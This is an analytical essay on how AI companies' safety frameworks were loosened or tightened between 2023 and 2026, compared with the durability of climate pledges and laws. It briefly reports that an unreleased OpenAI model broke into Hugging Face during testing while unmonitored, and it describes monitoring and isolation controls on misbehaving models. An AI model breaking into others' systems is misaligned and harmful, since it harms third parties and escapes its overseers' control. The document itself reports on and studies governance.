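OpenAI published its first safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023 and replaced it on 15 April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model rated above "medium risk". Under the new version, it can release a model with "High" capabilities once safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The change is smaller than it sounds, because the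 old rating took safeguards into account, while the new one describes what the model could do without them.

The new clause about competitors was a bigger concession. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements", according to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The company would first have to:

- confirm that the risks had really changed;
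- acknowledge the adjustment publicly;
- judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective".

Outsiders could easily check only the public acknowledgement. The last condition is also weak when it matters most. If a competitor released a dangerous model with no safeguards, almost any protection would be better than none.

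OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework, arguing that it didn't meet the criteria for severe harm. Political manipulation is now handled through OpenAI's usage rules and misuse investigations. The blogger thezvi found this argument unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, pointing out that the framework's first version had a Critical threshold for content that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief.

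Other parts of the framework improved. OpenAI began tracking self-improvement, a model's ability to speed up AI research, as a separate danger, and promised reports on how well its safeguards work. It also required protection against misbehaviour by some of its models during large-scale use inside the company. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new version, praises the clearer structure but says the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI had not said how sure it must be that a safeguard works.

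OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) attributes the rewrite to experience, more frequent releases and the prospect of much more capable models. It also mentions the growing number of developers, but as a reason for OpenAI to share its thinking with them.

Under the framework's strictest rule, if a model reaches the Critical threshold for hacking, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that its upcoming model Astra might have reached that threshold. During testing, another of its unreleased models had recently broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

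According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on models intended for release. It put its largest planned training run on hold and suspended many Astra workloads until they met new security rules. It also introduced monitoring that adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed for the activity it covers.

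The halt is good evidence that a voluntary framework can coincide with real sacrifice, but it was only partial. Some work on Astra continued under the strictest controls, and OpenAI itself writes the standard for ending a halt. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so, and described the safeguards for releasing it. OpenAI also had strong reasons to slow down without any framework, because one of its models had just broken into someone else's systems.

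OpenAI has since proposed going further. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to document a model's safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI is working on a framework to make this a rule.

### Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and revised it eight times by July 2026. The policy set out stricter levels of protection for more capable models. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if models become too capable for the protections in place.

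Anthropic's promise to pause always had an exception. Williams and Freund found that the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, required much less, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's risk thresholds without equivalent protections. Many readers still thought the promise was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

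Smaller revisions also tended to relax rules that had become inconvenient. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted to several lapses in following the first version, including a round of tests that finished three days late (Anthropic, 2026). The new version extended the interval between tests from three months to six, which Anthropic said would prevent rushed work. In May 2025, the same month it activated its next level of protection, Anthropic narrowed that level's security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of people using one without safeguards.

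The third version, of February 2026, removed the general promise to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Of the second group it writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams, in two situations:

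| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Delay until its own protections are at least as good |
| At least one competitor has such a model and can't make that argument | No promise to delay |

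The third row follows from the word "all" in the policy. Suppose Anthropic and three competitors each have a highly capable model, and two of the competitors have excellent safeguards but the third is careless. That one careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from its promise. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but that leaves the decision to whoever runs the company at the time.

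Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, especially for biological weapons. One company might be unable to achieve the highest levels of protection alone. And governments had acted on safety more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, in "an anti-regulatory political climate". According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

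Anthropic kept the protections it already had and added some new obligations. Every three to six months, it now publishes a report on the overall risk from its models, including some that it uses only internally. It also publishes a list of safety goals and grades itself against them. Outside experts must review the risk reports in certain circumstances. A later revision allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, to request such a review.

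Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came to see it more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. The old rules also gave it a reason to deny that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would have triggered expensive safeguards. They think it is better to be honest about such limits than to keep a promise nobody will follow. They still worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the extra reporting.

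Anthropic remains a signatory to the Seoul commitments, including clause IV, but its policy now sets out far fewer situations in which it would have to stop. It has arguably kept to the letter of the commitments, because it explained the change publicly.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024, shortly before the Seoul summit, and revised it in February and September 2025. The February version made Google's adoption of its own protocols depend partly on other companies. Google reasoned that one developer's security does little for society if the rest of the field doesn't match it. Also in February 2025, Google dropped a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, and Wildeford notes that it cited competition and geopolitics.

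The September version was stricter in at least one way, because it added a threshold for harmful manipulation. Google said the threshold built on its research into how models manipulate people. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework five months earlier, so the two companies moved in opposite directions despite facing the same government and much the same competition.

Meta's framework, first published in February 2025, promises that if a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta can't reduce the risk, "we will stop development", as METR quotes it. However, the threshold depends on whether the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. The clause doesn't mention competitors, but if Meta counts existing AI models among the alternatives available to an attacker, the threshold will become harder to reach as other companies release more capable models.

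xAI relies more than most companies on numerical test results, which should make its promises easier to check. But its finished framework of August 2025 describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize", and METR found a condition for halting deployment but none for halting development.

The companies also borrow from one another. OpenAI credited Meta's framework with helping shape its criteria for severe risks, and compared its new safeguards reports to Anthropic's. This borrowing has spread good ideas, but it could also spread weaker promises.

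### What the dates suggest about the cause

| Date | Company | Main change | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Broader exception for competitors' behaviour | Looser |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Own protocols may depend on other companies | Looser |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | May adjust to competitors; persuasion removed; more on misbehaving models | Mixed |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Threshold for harmful manipulation | Stricter |
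| February 2026 | Anthropic | No general promise to pause; regular risk reports | Mixed |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | More monitoring and isolation; slower training | Stricter |

Trump's return to office doesn't explain this sequence well. Anthropic broadened its exception three weeks before the November 2024 election. Google DeepMind's revision came two weeks after the inauguration, but also days before the Seoul deadline. The stricter changes of September 2025 and August 2026 both came under Trump.

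Politics probably contributed to Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy, since the company named it as a reason. Anthropic had hoped the policy would encourage governments to require similar safeguards of everyone, but by February 2026 it no longer expected the federal government to do so soon. This effect of turnover was indirect and slow, coming thirteen months after the inauguration. The evidence for it is also the company's own account, and blaming the political climate is more comfortable than admitting to commercial pressure.

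Changes in chief executive explain even less, because the same people ran Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind throughout these revisions. The staff responsible for the frameworks changed more. OpenAI reassigned the head of its preparedness team in July 2024, nine months before it rewrote its framework, and Anthropic appointed a new officer to oversee its policy in October 2024, when it published the second version. Neither case shows that the newcomer wanted weaker rules.

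Competition best fits the wording of the changes, since three of the companies now mention other developers' behaviour in their own rules. But it is hard to test with dates, because competition was intense throughout the period and a revision at any time would have seemed to follow from it. Six revisions at three companies and one hostile change of government are too few to separate these causes. The August 2026 changes at OpenAI have the clearest trigger, a security incident.

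### Erosion or learning from experience?

Many critics conclude from the rewrites that companies keep a safety promise only until it becomes a burden. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider any such promise from an AI company worthless. Wildeford had described the underlying problem a year earlier, which is that all companies may be better off if everyone is careful, but each can gain by being less careful than the rest.

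The companies reply that they wrote the first frameworks before anyone knew how to test for these dangers. This defense has some merit. Anthropic's difficulty in telling whether a model has crossed a threshold is a real scientific problem, and a rule that depends on an unclear test result is hard to follow. Anthropic also built the protections it had promised for models that could help with biological or chemical weapons, and began using them in 2025. It says the policy led it to develop better filters for dangerous requests.

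But lack of knowledge doesn't explain the clauses about competitors. Anthropic's reason was that pausing alone would sacrifice too much and might leave less careful developers in front, not that it had learned pausing was unnecessary for safety. That reasoning may be correct, but the companies already had competitors when they signed at Seoul, and clause IV contains no exception for competition.

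The timing of some changes also supports the critics. Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the month it first had to meet it, and as its models approached the higher thresholds, it dropped its promise to pause. However, OpenAI accepted delays and higher computing costs in 2026, and Anthropic's rewrite left its existing safeguards in place. Companies have mostly weakened their promises about future models, which become hard to keep only when those models arrive.

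Binding law now covers some of what AI companies promised. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and comply with it, whoever is president. OpenAI (2026) and Anthropic have each written a separate document to meet such requirements. Their voluntary frameworks contain promises that go beyond the law, which the companies can still revise themselves.

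## Which design features went with promises that lasted?

Seven features might help a promise outlast the people who made it: a basis in domestic law, a slow exit process, a permanent body that works on it, groups that profit from it, precise wording, modest demands, and agreement from rival parties. As an example of the first, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) made part of what AI companies had voluntarily promised a legal duty, and many governments have done the same with their climate pledges. Most of the evidence comes from climate policy, and much of it concerns national laws and policies rather than international pledges.

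### Domestic law

A new government can ignore a political promise, but it needs the legislature to change a law, and courts can enforce the law until then.

Carbon Brief's *What the Climate Change Act does* (2025) describes the best-known example, the UK's Climate Change Act of 2008. The act sets a binding emissions target for 2050. It also requires governments to set five-year limits on emissions, called carbon budgets, 12 years in advance, and to have policies that can meet them. An independent Climate Change Committee advises ministers and reports on their progress, but ministers can reject its advice. The act doesn't dictate particular policies, so Rishi Sunak was able to postpone the ban on new petrol cars without amending it.

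Five Conservative prime ministers inherited the UK's Climate Change Act from Labour and kept it. One of them, Theresa May, raised the 2050 target from an 80 percent cut to net zero. Governments that fell short of the act's requirements lost in court. In July 2022 the High Court ruled that the plan for the sixth carbon budget was unlawful because it lacked detail, and in May 2024 it found the replacement unlawful too. Oxford's Smith School notes that British policies kept changing, which often frustrated investors, while the framework around them stayed stable. This record suggests that the act did more to preserve the targets than to secure the policies needed to meet them.

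The UK's Climate Change Act may not protect ambitious climate targets for much longer. In June 2026 the House of Commons approved the seventh carbon budget by 329 votes to 93, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026). No Conservatives voted for it, and 85 voted against. The day before, the House of Lords had voted 61 to 60 for a motion that regretted the budget but didn't block it, according to UK Parliament's *Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026). A future parliament could repeal the whole act with an ordinary majority.

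By October 2025, 69 countries had such laws, known as climate framework laws. Averchenkova and Chan, who summarise research on four of these countries, say that a framework law makes climate goals politically harder to reverse but can't prevent backsliding by itself. They think the most important protections are businesses that have come to rely on the law and campaigners who can sue. Just over 40 percent of decided court cases challenging a government's overall climate policy have succeeded. Much of this research rests on interviews, including 73 with experts in Germany, Ireland and New Zealand, according to the Grantham Research Institute. Experts can describe how a law affected decisions but can't observe what the same government would have done without it.

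The estimated effect of climate laws on emissions is small. *Institutions and Climate Change* (Campos, Ginefra and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence, cites a multi-country study in which climate legislation reduced emissions by 0.78 percent in the short run and 1.79 percent in the long run. Campos and colleagues conclude that these laws mostly stop governments from backsliding and rarely bring about rapid change.

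Two recent rollbacks show how a government can weaken a framework law without repealing it. The New Zealand government that took office in November 2023 inherited a target of cutting methane from farming and waste by 24 to 47 percent from 2017 levels by 2050. In December 2025 it lowered the target to 14 to 24 percent, as RMLA's *New methane target set in Parliament* reported. The same amendment removed a rule that the country's emissions trading scheme had to be consistent with its Paris pledge. Such weakening is unusual, and Knox and Wolfgramm-King (2026) found that New Zealand was the only jurisdiction in their legal guide, *Climate Change Regulation 2026*, to have weakened its headline goal in the past 12 months.

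New York State weakened its climate law without a hostile change of leadership. The 2019 law required a 40 percent cut in emissions by 2030 and told the state's environment department to issue regulations by January 2024. Governor Kathy Hochul decided not to go ahead with the main programme, campaigners sued, and in October 2025 a court ordered the state to issue the rules or ask the legislature for relief. In May 2026 the legislature moved the deadline to the end of 2028 and changed how the state counts emissions. Under the UN's accounting method, which is close to the new one, New York's 2023 emissions are 191 million tonnes instead of 354 million, and its progress since 1990 is 24 percent instead of 14.8, according to Columbia Law School's *Unpacking New York State’s Rollback of its Landmark Climate Law* (2026).

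The law did restrain the state for a while. Hochul had to ask legislators in public to change it, whereas Trump could just let the AI companies' 2023 commitments lapse. But the legislators agreed once a court was about to make the law expensive.

### What the AI laws hold in place

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report on new frontier models, and tell the state about serious incidents. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is very little for companies of this size. Each company still writes its own framework and can loosen it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore encourages companies to keep their commitments but lets them decide how ambitious those commitments are, so it would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping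 its promise to pause.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The act requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator.

The EU's AI Act does more to set the level of ambition. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign but must still obey the act.

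The EU's law would be the hardest of the three for a hostile national government to remove, because repeal needs a proposal from the Commission and approval from both the European Parliament and a large majority of member states. But the EU can soften its own rules, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the law's requirements for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, though not the main duties on frontier models.

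The Trump administration has tried to override the state laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration needs Congress or the courts to override them. Some of the 2023 promises are now in state law, which they weren't when Trump took office.

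Moderate evidence supports the view that writing a promise into domestic law helps it last. A successor who wants to abandon the promise has to do so openly, and courts can enforce the law, but it lasts only as long as a legislature is willing to keep it.

### Treaties, executive agreements and notice periods

American practice offers little support for the idea that a treaty approved by a legislature is harder to leave than an agreement a president joined alone. The Environmental Law Institute's *The Global Fallout From America's Climate Retreat* notes that Obama joined the Paris Agreement without the Senate, while the Senate had unanimously approved the UN climate convention. Trump gave notice to leave both without asking the Senate. A long notice period should also help a promise last, because it gives a government time to change its mind or lose an election before the withdrawal takes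 effect.

Notice periods did delay the formal exits:

| Exit | Notice required | Time from taking office to exit |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, Kyoto Protocol | One year | 6 years 10 months |
| US, Paris Agreement (first exit) | One year, after a three-year wait | 3 years 9 months |
| US, Paris Agreement (second exit) | One year | 1 year |
| US, UN climate convention | One year | 2 years 1 month (due February 2027) |

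Trump declared in a 2025 order that the second US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement would take effect immediately, but the UN applied the agreement's one-year notice period, according to Lexology's *US Climate Regulation 2026* (2025). The notice period made little difference because Trump had already stopped carrying out the US pledge.

The delay mattered more the first time, when it limited the American absence to 107 days. If the notice period were longer than a presidential term, the next president could cancel the notice before the country left. That would protect membership, but it wouldn't ensure that the country kept its commitments during those four years.

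Senate approval may matter more for rejoining an agreement than for leaving it. Biden could rejoin the Paris Agreement on his own authority, but some lawyers think rejoining the UN climate convention would require a new Senate vote. If they are right, returning would take 67 senators, even though leaving took only the president's decision. Senate approval, which is meant to make a promise stronger, could then make one hostile administration's withdrawal harder to reverse.

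The founding AI texts have no notice periods for withdrawal. Adding one would be a small change, and it would at least make a government announce that it was leaving. But the evidence that legal form helps a promise last is weak, since it comes from a few exits by two countries.

### Permanent bodies with their own staff

An office with its own budget and staff can keep a programme running when ministers change. Campos and colleagues describe a study of 169 countries between 2000 and 2021 that compared emissions before and after governments set up a dedicated climate ministry. After five years, the ministries had lowered emissions by a cumulative 1.06 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person. The effect was distinguishable from zero only in countries with capable governments.

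*Climate policy portfolios that accelerate emission reductions* (Arvanitopoulos, Bulian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 3,917 policies from 43 countries. Policies were associated with faster reductions in emissions per unit of economic output in countries that had an energy or climate ministry. The study couldn't test independent advisory bodies like the British committee, because too few countries had one during the period studied.

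Both studies measure what governments achieved and offer little evidence on whether the bodies survived a hostile successor. Australia under Tony Abbott is a better test. Abbott closed the Climate Commission, which had no legal protection, within days, but the Senate saved three bodies that were protected by law. In Brazil, Jair Bolsonaro could dissolve the Amazon Fund's committees by decree because they had been created by decree. A body's legal basis seems to matter at least as much as its budget.

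Advisory bodies can also make backsliding more embarrassing. Averchenkova and Chan report that British parliamentarians referred to the Climate Change Committee more than 850 times in its first ten years, and most parties cited it. In Ireland, the equivalent council's evidence helped justify a higher carbon tax and an end to subsidies for burning peat. But a government can shrink such a body's role without abolishing it. A New Zealand bill of July 2026 would end the Climate Change Commission's duty to advise on policy before the government writes each emissions plan, according to the Ministry for the Environment's *About the amendment Bill*. The commission would still monitor progress.

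The closest equivalents in AI are the safety institutes, which survived their first changes of government, some under new names. The American and British governments set up their institutes without passing a law, so they resemble Australia's Climate Commission more than the bodies the Senate saved. Establishing them in law with multi-year budgets is probably the best-supported improvement.

### Groups that gain from the policy

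A policy can create groups that defend it, an effect political scientists call policy feedback. When a government subsidises solar power, for example, it creates a group of installers, manufacturers and investors who will lobby the next government to continue the subsidies.

Germany's support for renewable energy is the standard example of a policy protected by jobs. It created about 338,500 of them, more than the coal industry had. When the federal government tried to cut the subsidies in 2012, the upper house, which represents the states, blocked the law because several states had many of these jobs. Campos and colleagues contrast this with Britain, which cut its subsidies when they cost about £1 billion a year, while Germany put up with €7 billion. Jobs explain only part of this difference, because German coalitions also share the blame for unpopular costs, and energy-intensive companies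 negotiated exemptions.

Policies are more likely to fail when their costs are easy to see and their benefits are spread thinly. *Climate Action through Policy Expansion and/or Dismantling* (Schaub, Tosun and Jordan, 2024) found that governments ended climate policies outright much less often than they adopted new ones. Most of the increase in terminations between 2012 and 2014 came from Australia after Abbott replaced Labor. Terminations spiked again in 2020 across many countries, which may have had more to do with the pandemic than with elections. Schaub and colleagues warn that the data on ended policies are poor, and a count of terminations misses policies that a government only weakened.

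The repeals fit the theory fairly well. Abbott ended a carbon price that he could blame for higher bills, but the public funders of clean energy, which had paying clients, survived. Mark Carney also removed Canada's carbon price on consumers. The United States is the main counterexample. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 mobilised more than $300 billion of investment in clean energy, according to the Policy Center for the New South, yet within three years a determined new president and a Congress controlled by his party had curtailed or repealed its tax credits and grants. Perhaps the new industries had too little time to become politically powerful.

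Compensating likely opponents may work better than rewarding friends. Spain negotiated a support package for coal regions before closing their mines, and the governing party's vote share then rose by 1.8 percentage points in affected municipalities compared with similar places elsewhere. *Strategic Globalization* (Nzelibe, 2011) reaches a similar conclusion about international agreements. It argues that barriers to exit aren't enough, because hostile successors often undermine a commitment without formally leaving it, so the commitment has to benefit some important members of the other side. The North American trade agreement of 1993, for instance, came with side agreements that appealed to groups within the Democratic Party, whose union supporters opposed it.

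AI safety promises have created few defenders so far. Companies that test and audit models benefit from these promises, and the White House Accord will bring auditors some business if the signatories meet their December deadline. But testing and auditing companies are tiny compared with the developers that would bear the cost of stricter rules. In August 2025 investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favour strict AI regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in early 2026, which suggests that a developer can also see an advantage in rules that bind its competitors.

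### Precise wording

A precise promise is easier to check, so a successor should find it harder to break unnoticed. Arvanitopoulos and colleagues found that emissions per unit of output fell faster in countries with absolute targets than in countries with relative ones. Absolute targets usually specify a cut from a fixed year such as 1990. The finding fits the problems with adjustable baselines in Brazil's and Argentina's pledges, but it doesn't show that the wording of the targets caused the faster fall.

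Governments that expect difficulty keeping their promises may word them more vaguely. Klessig (2026), in *How Countries Frame Their Climate Commitments*, used software to analyse 93 national pledges and found that countries more dependent on fossil fuels were less specific about which institutions would carry them out. More democratic countries were also slightly less specific. Klessig suggests that established democracies have less need to prove they can deliver, so vague wording isn't always a sign of weak intentions.

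Precision can also make a promise less durable. New York's law set a firm deadline, which allowed campaigners to win in court and led the state to change the law. The new target for 2040 requires regulations to achieve a 60 percent cut only "to the maximum extent feasible and cost-effective", which will be much harder to enforce.

An early dispute under SB 53 was also about wording. In February 2026 The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model rated "High" for hacking, without protections against misbehaviour that OpenAI's own framework seemed to require. OpenAI denied this, saying the rule applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, but admitted that the text was ambiguous. If a framework is ambiguous, so is the legal duty to follow it. Clear wording helps outsiders detect a broken promise, but there is little evidence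 that it stops a hostile government from breaking one.

### Moderate ambition and the credibility survey

Melnick and Smith's model predicts that a moderate pledge binds a reluctant successor more than a very ambitious pledge does, which suggests that modest promises should last longer. Two of the hostile turnovers fit this prediction. Canada left the Kyoto Protocol when its target was far out of reach. In Australia, Abbott kept an undemanding target that his party had already accepted. Among AI companies, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause but kept the safeguards it had already built.

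The best-known study of whether countries will keep their climate pledges seems to show the opposite. In *Determining the credibility of commitments in international climate policy*, Victor, Lumkowsky and Dannenberg (2022) asked government officials and scientists who work on climate policy to rate the ambition and credibility of their own country's pledges and those of other countries and regions. In these ratings, the countries with the boldest pledges also had the most credible ones. Europe was rated exceptionally well and the United States poorly.

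Brookings' *Success of the Paris Agreement hinges on the credibility of national climate goals* reports that the quality of a country's political institutions explained more of the variation in credibility than any other factor. Economic factors, such as how much a country would lose from climate change or from cutting emissions, were not statistically significant. It says that good institutions create stable policies, which encourage companies to make investments that pay off slowly. It also says that the results ease a common fear that governments will make ambitious voluntary pledges they don't intend to keep.

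This is useful evidence about reputation, but it measures what experts expected in 2020, not what later happened. The researchers promised respondents anonymity to discourage them from flattering their own governments, though some probably still did. In Inside Climate News' *Is the Paris Agreement Working?*, Lumkowsky said the low American rating partly reflected Trump's policies at the time. Experts surveyed a year later might have rated the US higher, which would have made Biden's pledge look more credible than it turned out to be.

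The survey and the model can both be right because they treat ambition differently. The experts rated it relative to a country's economic strength, while the model concerns how far a pledge exceeds what the next government wants to do. A bold European pledge may be moderate by the model's standard, because most of the parties likely to govern support it. The case for moderate ambition is therefore mainly theoretical and depends on guessing who will win the next election.

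### Support from more than one party

A successor that helped write a promise has less reason to attack it. The Climate Change Act began as a campaigners' draft that the Conservative leader, David Cameron, championed while Labour was still resisting it. In October 2008, 131 Conservatives voted for the act and five against. The party kept it for 17 years, 14 of them in government, before Kemi Badenoch called it "Labour's law" and promised to repeal it.

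New Zealand's agreement didn't last as long. James Shaw, a Green minister, and Todd Muller of the opposition National Party negotiated the country's climate law over about a year, and parliament passed it unanimously in 2019. According to The Spinoff, that consensus had collapsed six years later, under a government led by National. The US Senate also unanimously supported the UN climate convention, but Trump decided to leave it.

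Cross-party support seems to help promises last longer, but parties change and later leaders don't feel bound by what their predecessors supported. In AI, the British institute has the clearest support from both main parties. The 99 to 1 vote in the US Senate encouraged supporters of state regulation, but senators had many reasons to protect the states' powers, and few had to say which safety rules they wanted.

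### Did the design matter, or the government that chose it?

Von Stein's objection that treaties attract states already willing to comply also applies to design features. If governments that intend to keep their promises choose stronger designs, those designs will be more common among promises that last, even if they have no effect.

Imagine 100 countries, half of them committed to climate action and half reluctant. Committed countries keep their promises 90 percent of the time and reluctant ones 40 percent of the time, whether or not they have a framework law. But 40 of the 50 committed countries pass such a law, compared with 10 of the 50 reluctant ones.

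| | Committed countries | Reluctant countries | Promises kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a law | 40, of which 36 keep their promise | 10, of which 4 keep it | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| Without a law | 10, of which 9 keep their promise | 40, of which 16 keep it | 25 of 50 (50%) |

The law appears to raise the survival rate by 30 percentage points, although it has no effect. Much of the research on climate institutions faces this problem. An earlier framework from the LSE lists eight signs that a pledge is credible, and one of them is that the country has no history of reversing its policies. A clean record may predict durability well, but it doesn't show which design would make an unreliable country more reliable.

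Researchers can reduce the problem by following the same country over time, as the studies of climate ministries do, which removes the influence of lasting national traits. But a newly elected government may have the same reason for both creating a ministry and cutting emissions. Sudden shocks are more informative because no government chooses them. After the oil crises of the 1970s, countries with proportional voting and strong welfare states kept their fuel taxes high, while countries with winner-take-all elections let them fall by 20 to 40 percent in real terms over a decade. The difference appeared only where unions supported the taxes or stayed neutral. This is some of the best evidence that institutions matter, but a country can't easily change its voting system to protect a pledge.

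The bias can also make strong designs look less durable than they are. If governments choose strong designs when they expect trouble, those designs will face harder tests and fail more often. Costa Rica's officials, for example, put their commitments into an international pledge because they expected the next government to disagree. For both reasons, hostile turnovers are the most useful cases, but the climate record has only seven.

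### Can an anchor provoke a backlash?

Some researchers think locking in a promise can make it less durable. Nzelibe argues that opponents resist international commitments hardest when they see them as a way for their rivals to control future policy. When President Truman and his allies supported UN human rights treaties after the Second World War, Republicans and conservative Southern Democrats blocked them. Conservative senators then tried to amend the Constitution to make treaties harder to ratify. In Britain, politicians who object to the policies that governments have adopted under the Climate Change Act now target the Act itself.

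Flexible arrangements may avoid some of this. Campos and colleagues cite research finding that 81 percent of the climate policies the EU had adopted since 1992 were still in force. The EU kept its long-term targets while repeatedly changing the policies for meeting them. Schaub and colleagues report that when the costs of supporting renewable energy became a concern, Sweden, Germany and France adjusted their schemes gradually, whereas Spain eventually dismantled its scheme completely.

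The 81 percent figure overstates how well EU policies have lasted, because a policy can stay in force after a government has weakened it, and the European Commission has retreated from its planned ban on combustion engines. Flexibility also makes it easy for a hostile successor to weaken a promise. OpenAI and Anthropic weakened theirs by revising their own frameworks, even without a change in leadership. The best compromise on this evidence is to write the goal and the duty to report into law and let officials revise the methods. The EU's AI Act and its code of practice roughly follow this pattern. SB 53 also writes the duty to report into law, but it lets each company revise the goal as well as the methods.

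### The features ranked

In this ranking, "moderate" means studies designed to isolate an effect, or several contrasting cases, suggest the feature helps. "Weak" means the support comes from theory or a few cases, or the evidence conflicts.

| Feature | Best climate evidence | Main evidence against | AI counterpart | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent bodies with a legal basis | Australian bodies that Abbott couldn't abolish; study of climate ministries | No measurable effect in less capable states | Safety institutes | Moderate |
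| Groups that gain | German renewable subsidies; Spanish coal regions | Rapid repeal of US clean-energy support | Auditors and evaluators, still small | Moderate |
| Domestic law | UK Climate Change Act | Rollbacks in New Zealand and New York | SB 53, RAISE Act, EU AI Act | Moderate |
| Cross-party origin | 17 years of Conservative support in the UK | Collapse in New Zealand after six years | British AI institute | Weak |
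| Precise wording | Faster cuts under absolute targets | New York changed its law once a court enforced it | Thresholds in company frameworks | Weak |
| Moderate ambition | Australia's 2020 target compared with Canada's Kyoto target | Experts rate bold pledges as more credible | Existing safeguards compared with promises to pause | Weak |
| Treaty form and notice periods | Short American absence from Paris in 2020–21 | US exit from a treaty the Senate had approved | None in the founding texts | Weak |

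## How far does the climate record carry over to AI, and what does it predict?

Most of the evidence about which promises last comes from climate policy, and AI isn't much like climate change. A few companies build the most capable AI systems and replace them within months, and rival powers want these systems for war as well as commerce. Some of these differences make AI promises more fragile than climate pledges, but others could help them survive or bring them back.

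### Should AI have a Paris Agreement of its own?

When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, Slaughter (2015) argued that its shortcomings as a treaty were its greatest strengths as a model for global governance. In *What AI Governance Demands*, former Spanish foreign minister Ana Palacio (2026) applied the idea to AI, calling for a framework broader than national regulation and more flexible than a classic treaty. Her framework would include mandatory incident reporting, independent testing of dangerous systems, and political bodies that could impose consequences (*AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, a reprint of the essay in Pearls and Irritations). The Paris Agreement has no such bodies, so her proposal is a stricter agreement with a similar cycle of updates.

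*Towards A Global AI Governance Framework Through Lessons From The Paris Agreement* (2026) also concludes that the model could work for AI if countries phase it in and make allowances for developing nations. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* raises more doubts. It notes that governments under the climate agreement can set impossible or undemanding goals and hesitate to criticise others for fear of drawing attention to their own failures. It adds that most experts who compare the two fields would prefer a scientific body like the IPCC to another treaty.

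The economist Scott Barrett thinks the Paris Agreement lacks the incentives and penalties needed to make countries do their part (Inside Climate News, *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*). Perlo (2025) objects in *After Paris* that it took 21 annual conferences to produce a deal whose emission cuts aren't binding. Perlo wants governments to start drafting binding AI agreements now, so that a text is ready when the risks become concrete.

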